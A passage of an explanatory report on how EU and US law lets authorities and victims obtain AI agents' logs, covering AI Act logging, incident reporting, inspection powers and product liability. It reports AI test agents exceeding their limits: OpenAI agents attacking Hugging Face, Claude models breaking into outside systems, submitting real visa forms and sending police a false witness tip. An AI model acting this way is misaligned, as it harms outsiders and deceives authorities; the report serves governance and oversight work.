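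The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. The article doesn't list which events a hiring agent must log.

The software firm could therefore record each applicant's score and argue that it needn't save the chain of thought. The authority could reasonably reply that the scores might reveal that older women did badly but wouldn't help explain why, though nobody has tested either argument.

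ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, entered its final draft ballot on August 28, 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the logging rules it covers. The details of the standard could then matter more to an investigator than the general wording of Article 12.

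Both the software firm and the retailer must keep their logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. In the invoice fraud, the manufacturer noticed its loss after 42 days, so six months would have been more than enough.

Discrimination can take months to notice, because each rejection looks normal by itself. The software firm must keep its technical documentation for ten years after releasing the system. If applicants complained eight months after their rejections, an authority could still read how the agent was supposed to work, but the logs of how it handled their applications might be gone.

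### Logs that nobody in charge controls

The six-month duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The same phrase limits an authority's access: under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*, a provider must open its automatically generated logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request, but only the logs it controls. In the hiring case, several companies hold parts of the record:

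| Record | Likely holder | Does the six-month duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's instructions and the final decisions | Retailer | Yes, if the system logged them |
| The agent's scores and tool calls | Software firm | Yes, if the system logged them |
| The model's raw chain of thought | Developer | Probably not |
| The reference service's record of each lookup | Reference service | No |

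The Act doesn't define "control". If EU courts asked, as US courts do in discovery, whether a company has a legal right to obtain a record, the answer would depend on the software firm's contract with the developer.

Article 25 requires a provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the July amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. But the provider needs only the logs under its control to comply, so it could argue that a contract that leaves the model's reasoning with the supplier is enough.

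Encryption makes the phrase even less useful, because the software firm could store the agent's encrypted reasoning for six months and then hand it to an authority that couldn't read it.

If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information from the model's developer. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then enforces access and has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

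This should work for questions about how the developer trained or tested the model. It is less clear whether "information related to the general-purpose AI model" includes the record of one retailer's run. The national authority must also first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information on its own, and by then a developer that deletes records after 30 days may have none left. The article doesn't help the authority get records from the reference service, which supplies neither the hiring system nor the model.

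The retailer could also create the problem itself by taking a general office assistant and using it to rank applicants. Article 25 would then make the retailer the provider, with all the logging and reporting duties. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that customers mustn't turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer can put that in its terms of use, which would leave the retailer responsible for a record it may have had no way to make.

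### When a company must report an incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, leads directly or indirectly to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

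Illegal discrimination by the hiring agent would count as a violation of fundamental rights. Article 73 of the Act requires the software firm to report it to the Spanish authority as soon as the firm establishes that the agent caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. The firm must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the retailer becomes aware of the incident.

The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is roughly a breach that harms people in at least two EU countries other than the one it came from. If the same German-made agent had also rejected older women in France, the software firm might have only two days.

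These deadlines are useful only if somebody notices the incident. The retailer has to monitor the agent and, when it identifies a serious incident, immediately inform the software firm and then the authority. But a retailer that sees only a list of suitable candidates may not know that anything is wrong. Cruise's engineers knew within hours that their car had dragged a woman. Someone at the retailer or the software firm would have to compare hundreds of rejections before finding anything to report.

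A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During this work, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The ban on altering the system gives the evidence only limited protection. The provider has to inform the authority but needn't wait for permission. The ban also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a developer that retires an old model on its normal schedule may not be breaking it. The authority could then receive a complete log and still be unable to rerun the applications on the model that rejected them.

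The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission immediately and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on reporting serious incidents by August 2, 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template for comment that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns across many systems. An early warning needs less detail than an investigation, so an authority would usually have to ask for the log separately.

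### What an inspector can see

Once the logging rules apply, the Spanish authority could first demand the software firm's logs and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 74* also entitles it to full access, remotely if necessary, to the data the firm used to train, validate and test the system. The data might show, for example, that the firm had hardly tested the agent on applicants over 50.

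An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has already tried tests and audits based on the firm's data and documents or found that they aren't enough. Trying tests first makes sense for a hiring agent, which an expert could test by submitting the same CV with two different ages.

The EU's general product rules give authorities further powers, including unannounced visits to a company's premises. Authorities can use these powers for any AI system the Act covers, high-risk or not, but only to check whether a company complies with the law.

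Before the July amendments, Article 77 also let equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions request documentation directly from companies. They now send the request to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority must provide the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. It can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred.

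A different regulator is responsible if the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the agent. If the American developer sold the hiring agent itself, it would report incidents to the AI Office, which has exclusive authority over it. The Spanish retailer would still answer to the Spanish authority, so each regulator could hold only part of the record.

The AI Office has unusually clear powers over these products. It can:

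- order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain how it works
- order a company to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff
- appoint independent experts

The power to order that records be kept is the most valuable of these after an incident, because it can stop routine deletion before anyone has decided which records matter. The Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power, though a country's own law may. If entering the premises requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but can't ask to see the AI Office's file or decide whether the investigation is necessary.

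The AI Office can request information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it must tell the truth. A formal decision obliges it to answer, and a company that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover.

### Fines and confidentiality

According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, most breaches of duty under the Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. Misleading an authority can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. In both cases, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small firms.

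The Act doesn't list failure to report an incident among the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million. If a national authority is in charge, the penalty depends on that country's law. The AI Office can impose fines up to the €15 million limit for any breach by a company it supervises. A German software firm under a national authority and an American developer under the AI Office could therefore face quite different penalties for failing to report the same kind of incident.

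Authorities can demand information even when it contains trade secrets. Article 78 requires them to keep those secrets confidential, request only data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings.

These rules make companies more willing to hand over records, but they also keep the records from victims. Material that the AI Office collects under its powers over AI systems may be used only for the Act's purposes, which don't include helping an applicant sue. The Office must publish its decisions to fine companies, including the companies' names and its main findings. These decisions could help a rejected applicant understand what went wrong, but probably years later.

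### Incidents involving the model itself

Under Article 55, a company that trains a general-purpose model posing "systemic risk" has its own duty to document serious incidents and report relevant information and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, which includes the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, unlike the rules for hiring agents.

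"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives specific deadlines. Experts wrote the code for the Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The deadlines resemble those for high-risk systems, with one important addition:

| Harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
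|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep its incident documentation for at least five years.

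The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It must also describe the available evidence of what the model did. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It should also mention related patterns, such as near misses.

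A good final report would contain much of what Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have, but it would still be the company's own account, and the code doesn't require the full log. The Commission's draft guidance won't change this because it covers only high-risk systems, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include transcripts of an agent's run. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may use outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

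Refusing either demand or supplying misleading information can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect in August 2026.

METR's investigators at OpenAI couldn't run the internal model behind most of the agents, and they had no power to compel access. The Commission could have compelled access if the Act covered that model. But Articles 91 and 92 don't let the Commission enter premises or order a company to stop deleting data. The AI Office has both powers over a product like ChatGPT, but apparently neither over the underlying model.

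### The first information requests

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks, sending its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. One set of questions covered safety and another covered copyright and transparency.

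Although each letter was titled "Simple request for information", a company would take a real risk by not answering. Article 91, which covers models, obliges the provider to supply what the Commission requests. The distinction between requests a company may ignore and those it must answer comes from the rules on AI systems.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a question about OpenAI's agents by telling providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

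The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic focused on the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

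OpenAI had filed an incident report by early September (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). On November 16, the AI Office updated the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no public sign that the Office has obtained the agents' raw transcripts, evaluated a model or fined anyone over these incidents.

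### Does the Act cover tests before release?

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents carried it out during a test. Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model or system on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before their release. The internal research model behind most of the agents seems to fit both exclusions.

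The exclusion for unreleased models might not apply. It wouldn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which the remaining agents ran on, if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU. The exclusion also doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. But OpenAI had set up a simulated test, and the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so a court might hesitate to apply it to an accidental escape.

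The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, so a provider's duties can start before release. This helps authorities if the company eventually sells the model, but it doesn't clearly help with a research model that the company never releases, even if the model hacks its way out of the company's systems.

The Commission's best argument is probably that OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the models it already sells. If a research model trained by similar methods broke into another company, the attack is evidence about whether OpenAI's risk assessments and safeguards are adequate. The Commission could therefore demand the transcripts under Article 91 to assess OpenAI's compliance, even if the attack itself fell outside the Act. OpenAI could object that the research model differs too much from its products, but the Commission would need to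 see at least some of the records to judge that objection.

Lawmakers should close this gap. The exclusion reasonably spares researchers paperwork on experiments that affect nobody else, but there is little reason for it to apply once an experiment has damaged an outsider's systems. A short amendment could require companies to report such an incident and preserve the logs, without changing the rules for ordinary research.

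### Victims and the purchasing agent

The Act offers little help to the furniture manufacturer that lost €200,000 to a forged invoice. Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the software firm probably has no duty under the Act to log the agent's actions, keep the records for six months or report the loss. The model's developer has to report serious harm to property if the model poses systemic risk, but it may never hear of the fraud, and one stolen payment might not count as serious harm.

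The manufacturer can complain to an authority under Article 85, which is open to companies as well as individuals. The authority could use its general powers to ask the software firm for documents, but only to check whether the firm had broken the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to a purchasing agent. If the developer had itself sold the agent, the AI Office could order the developer to keep the log, but again only to check compliance with the Act.

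The rejected job applicants will be in a better position once the high-risk rules apply. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer would have to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the explanation CK won from Dun & Bradstreet under data protection law, this one wouldn't include the underlying record.

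The explanation may not be very good, because Article 86 binds the retailer, not the software firm or the developer. If the retailer received only a score, it might honestly report that the agent considered the applicant's experience too limited. The applicant couldn't tell from this whether the agent had accepted younger people with the same experience. The authority could find out by comparing the logs, but the applicant would probably have to bring a claim for damages to see them herself.

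## What an injured person can demand under the EU Product Liability Directive

A person harmed by an AI system has to sue for compensation, because the authorities that enforce the AI Act can obtain a company's logs but can't award damages. Courts in much of the EU have traditionally given claimants less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. From December 9, 2026, the new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to evidence that the manufacturer holds. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a claimant may be able to win without seeing the logs.

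### Products and countries the directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new directive explicitly covers it. Under its recitals (the explanatory notes that open an EU law), this includes software that customers use over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

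The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", which would have left products released that day under neither directive, because the old one covered only products released before then. The EU corrected the mistake in May. The new rules may also cover older agents, because a product counts as new once a software update has substantially modified it.

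A directive needs national legislation before people can use it against a company, and some countries will miss the deadline. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed in October with the first comprehensive revision of its product liability law since 1989 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's law would take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent parliament a bill by December 4, according to Januschewsky. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

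If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state, but neither route is a dependable way to get a log.

### From a plausible claim to the log

Suppose a German woman with diabetes starts using a new home-care agent in 2027. It reads her prescriptions and tells her through a speaker how much insulin to inject. Her doctor has prescribed 4 units, but one evening the agent tells her to take 40, and the overdose causes a lasting injury. She sues the agent's maker for €80,000, of which €45,000 is for care and lost earnings and €35,000 is for pain and suffering. The maker replies that her daughter typed 40 into the app that morning, and the agent's log would show whether the daughter did.

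Article 9 gives the patient a right to evidence only once she has sued. National law governs what she can get before then. She must also present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She could use the prescription, the hospital's records, the dose stored in her insulin pen and a statement from a neighbour who heard the instruction. That should be enough, because at this stage she doesn't have to prove that the agent was defective. An American plaintiff can start discovery with less, since a US complaint needn't include evidence.

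The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". For the patient, that would mean the log of the evening's run and the history of her stored dose. The court can also require the maker to create new documents by compiling or sorting evidence it already has.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court must consider the interests of everyone affected, including third parties such as the maker's other customers, and should prevent unspecific searches. The patient could easily justify a request for one evening's log about her own insulin, but a request for thousands of other patients' logs would be much harder to justify because they contain those patients' health data. She could instead ask for the maker's reports of similar dosing errors with the names removed. The maker can also demand evidence from her, such as the data in her insulin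 pen.

The court can require the maker to present its evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost and effort are reasonable. Some of the transcripts that METR's investigators read at OpenAI were millions of tokens long, and a patient with one lawyer couldn't read even one of them. A timeline of every change to her dose would help her more, but the maker would write it, so her expert also needs the original log to check the timeline against.

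A trade secret doesn't automatically excuse the maker from disclosure, but the court can limit who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or release a redacted version. Germany's chambers of commerce argued in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation as a defence against fishing expeditions. In a statement to the German parliament, Wagner called for an in camera procedure, in which a judge can examine secret evidence without showing all of it to the other side.

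An in camera procedure would suit a dispute over whether something is secret, but it would be a poor way to decide why the agent gave the figure 40, because the patient couldn't challenge evidence she hadn't seen.

The German government doesn't seem to expect many such disputes. It estimated in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that disclosure would cost companies about €26,000 a year in total, less than a third of this patient's claim.

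### What the patient has to prove

The patient normally has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 10 makes some of this easier:

| Situation | Defect | Link between defect and injury |
|---|---|---|
| No presumption applies | She proves it | She proves it |
| The maker doesn't disclose the log | Presumed | Presumed if the injury is typical of the defect |
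| The agent lacks a logging function that the law requires | Presumed | Presumed if the injury is typical of the defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | Presumed | She has to prove that the malfunction caused the injury |
| The maker discloses the log, but proof is still excessively difficult | Presumed if she shows it is likely | Presumed if she shows it is likely |

In every situation, she still has to prove her injury and the €80,000.

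Suppose that without the log, the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent got the dose wrong by itself and a 40% chance that the daughter entered the wrong dose. German judges generally have to be convinced of a fact, and 60% is well short of that, so without a presumption the patient would get nothing.

If the maker withholds the log, the judge presumes that the agent was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. The maker's explanation about the daughter is only 40% likely, so it doesn't rebut the presumption. The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker withheld the log to hide something, whereas American courts require proof of intent before imposing the harshest penalties for lost data.

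She must still connect the defect to her injury. The directive presumes this link once she has "established" a defect, but it is unclear whether a presumed defect counts as established. It would be odd if it didn't, because the maker could then benefit from its own refusal. She probably doesn't need the presumption, since the pen recorded 40 units and the hospital recorded their effect on her. She would recover the full €80,000.

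Suppose the maker hands over the log. It shows that the stored dose changed from 4 to 40 but not why, and the daughter denies touching the app. To prove a defect, the patient might have to explain how an AI model works internally, which the recitals give as an example of excessive difficulty. She would then need to show only that a defect was likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", but a 60% probability should be enough if it means more likely than not. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

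The remaining presumptions help her less. A tenfold overdose looks like an obvious malfunction if the agent made up the number, but the parties dispute whether it did. She also can't yet rely on a missing logging function, because the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices doesn't start until August 2028.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Unless national rules on late evidence prevent it, the maker could still produce the log to show that the daughter entered 40 and that the agent warned the patient about the sudden increase. If the agent gave no warning, the log might hurt the maker's case, since people can reasonably expect a medication assistant to flag a tenfold dose. A mistake by the daughter wouldn't reduce the award if the agent was also defective, but the patient's own carelessness could. If the patient ignored a warning on her pen and the court held her 25% responsible,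 she would get €60,000.

The maker might also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany generally allows this defence, but Finland doesn't. The defence could appeal to AI companies, whose models sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, but they would need to produce their own test records to make it convincing.

### Where a presumption is a poor substitute for the log

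A company might prefer to lose one patient's case rather than disclose a log that proves its product is flawed. Under the recitals, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. If 500 other patients had similar injuries, the log could therefore help all of them, and claims of €80,000 each would come to €40 million. If the company withheld the log, the resulting presumption would probably help only the patient who sued. She would be compensated without anyone learning why the agent gave the figure of 40.

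A company may avoid disclosure even more easily by deleting the log. The directive doesn't require companies to preserve evidence, and a log that no longer exists is arguably not at the defendant's disposal. The patient has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but a developer may delete its copy of the log after 30 days. German courts can hold culpable destruction of evidence against a party under national law, but routine deletion before anyone complained might not count as culpable.

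Article 9 entitles the patient to evidence only from the companies she has sued, and leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law. If the maker built its agent on another company's model, she may need to sue the model's developer too. She can if the model was a defective component that made the agent defective. When the developer is outside the EU, she can instead sue whoever imported the model or acts as the developer's authorised representative in the EU. But that company may not have the log, and a court can't punish it for failing to disclose something it can't obtain.

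### Who gets nothing

The furniture manufacturer whose purchasing agent paid a forged €200,000 invoice can't use the directive at all. Only natural persons can claim compensation for their injuries and losses, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner didn't use for work

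The directive doesn't cover "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any of these harms. A pensioner whose shopping agent sent €2,000 to a fraudster would therefore get nothing. The rejected job applicants would also get nothing, because discrimination isn't on the list. Someone whose agent deleted her family photos could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a free backup.

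The directive could help a European family whose child died after conversations with a chatbot. The company might argue that its chatbot supplied only information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. The maker of the home-care agent could argue the same about the spoken dose. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by an Austrian newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

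The patient can answer, with good reason, that the agent calculated a dose for her from her own records, whereas a newspaper prints the same words for everyone. She can also point to the recitals, which recognise that software can cause damage through its execution. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national laws that require proof of fault, such as negligence. According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, it would also have covered harm to companies and helped claimants show that an AI system had caused their loss.

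The proposed AI Liability Directive's rules on evidence went further than Article 9. For high-risk AI systems, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence before a lawsuit, if the company had already refused the victim's request. The court could also have ordered the company to preserve the evidence. If a company being sued disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

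The rejected job applicants would have benefited most, because AI for hiring is high-risk and they could have asked for the logs before deciding whether to sue. The furniture manufacturer would have gained less. It could have claimed as a company, and a court might have presumed a causal link if proving one was excessively difficult. But purchasing agents aren't high-risk, so the manufacturer would have had no right to the log and would still have had to show that the software firm was at fault.

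The proposed AI Liability Directive met resistance from the start. Kosma Złotowski, a conservative Polish member of the European Parliament, urged colleagues to reject it as premature, unsupported by evidence and harmful to innovation, according to Werner (2025), in *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

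Some who wanted stronger rules also disliked the proposal. A study described in MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) warned that withdrawing the proposal would probably leave Europe with a patchwork of national laws, but judged the original text worse than no law. The study recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, under which companies would pay for the harm without the victim having to prove fault (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*). Victims would then have less need for records of what a company's staff knew, but they might still need the log to show that the AI system caused the harm.

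The attacks by OpenAI's agents revived the debate. On October 22, 2026, the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability law that would also cover testing and development. Such a law might help a company like Hugging Face, which can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

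But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei pointed out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Even if lawmakers can't agree on who should pay for harm from AI, they could revive the rules on preserving evidence and disclosing it before a lawsuit, and extend them to agents that aren't high-risk. The furniture manufacturer could then ask a court to order that the log of the €200,000 payment be preserved while the company worked out whom to sue.

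## Incident reporting after Claude's false police tip

A court order to preserve a log helps only someone who knows that an AI agent was involved. At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know where the tip had come from until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask witnesses to come forward. Claude filled in the site's form, claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe the killer. Anthropic's instructions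 prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but not filling in forms in general.

Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

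In another test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). This happened once in May and 19 times in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

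Anthropic says these incidents had minimal impact, which seems fair. But a detective who took the tip seriously could have spent days looking for a suspect nobody had seen. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### What the police and the State Department received

Once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the website's records. The website's system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Like the bank in the invoice fraud, the police had a record of what arrived, but they couldn't tell from it that an AI system had sent it.

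Anthropic's transcript would show the instructions Claude received, and Claude's chain of thought might show why it posed as a witness. There is no public sign that the police or the State Department asked for the transcript, or that Anthropic offered it to them. Anthropic says that it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, but a company can notify an agency without showing it any records. Anthropic told the public even less, leaving out the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

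The police might have had trouble forcing Anthropic to hand over the transcript. Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. But a person must have that knowledge, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it. The police couldn't get a search warrant without probable cause to suspect a crime.

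### Searching 481 million transcripts

Before disclosing the false police tip, Anthropic had reported on July 30 of the same year that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet.

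Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found a fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts that belonged in that group, including those that revealed the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, the nonprofit that had also studied OpenAI's agents.

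Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic published this result on September 9, more than seven weeks after the false tip, and didn't find the tip until 19 days later. Perhaps the search didn't cover that test, or the reviewers were looking for break-ins and passed over a web form. OpenAI's first search for METR had been too narrow in a similar way. At both companies, more evidence turned up after METR became involved.

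Anthropic could still find the tip in September because it had kept its test transcripts. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip through the API, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy after 30 days, and perhaps nobody would have known about it.

Network logs might have exposed the earlier break-ins sooner. They list a computer's outgoing connections, so a reviewer can use them to find out that a supposedly isolated model is online without reading its transcript. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House members asked whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The members had asked in August whether Anthropic or Irregular, a company they linked to the tests, had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and they complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question.

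### What California and New York require

Two states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

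Both laws cover "frontier models", which in California means general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. SB 53 requires the developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
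- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

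| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who gets the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

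If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can seek them. A victim can't sue a company for failing to report.

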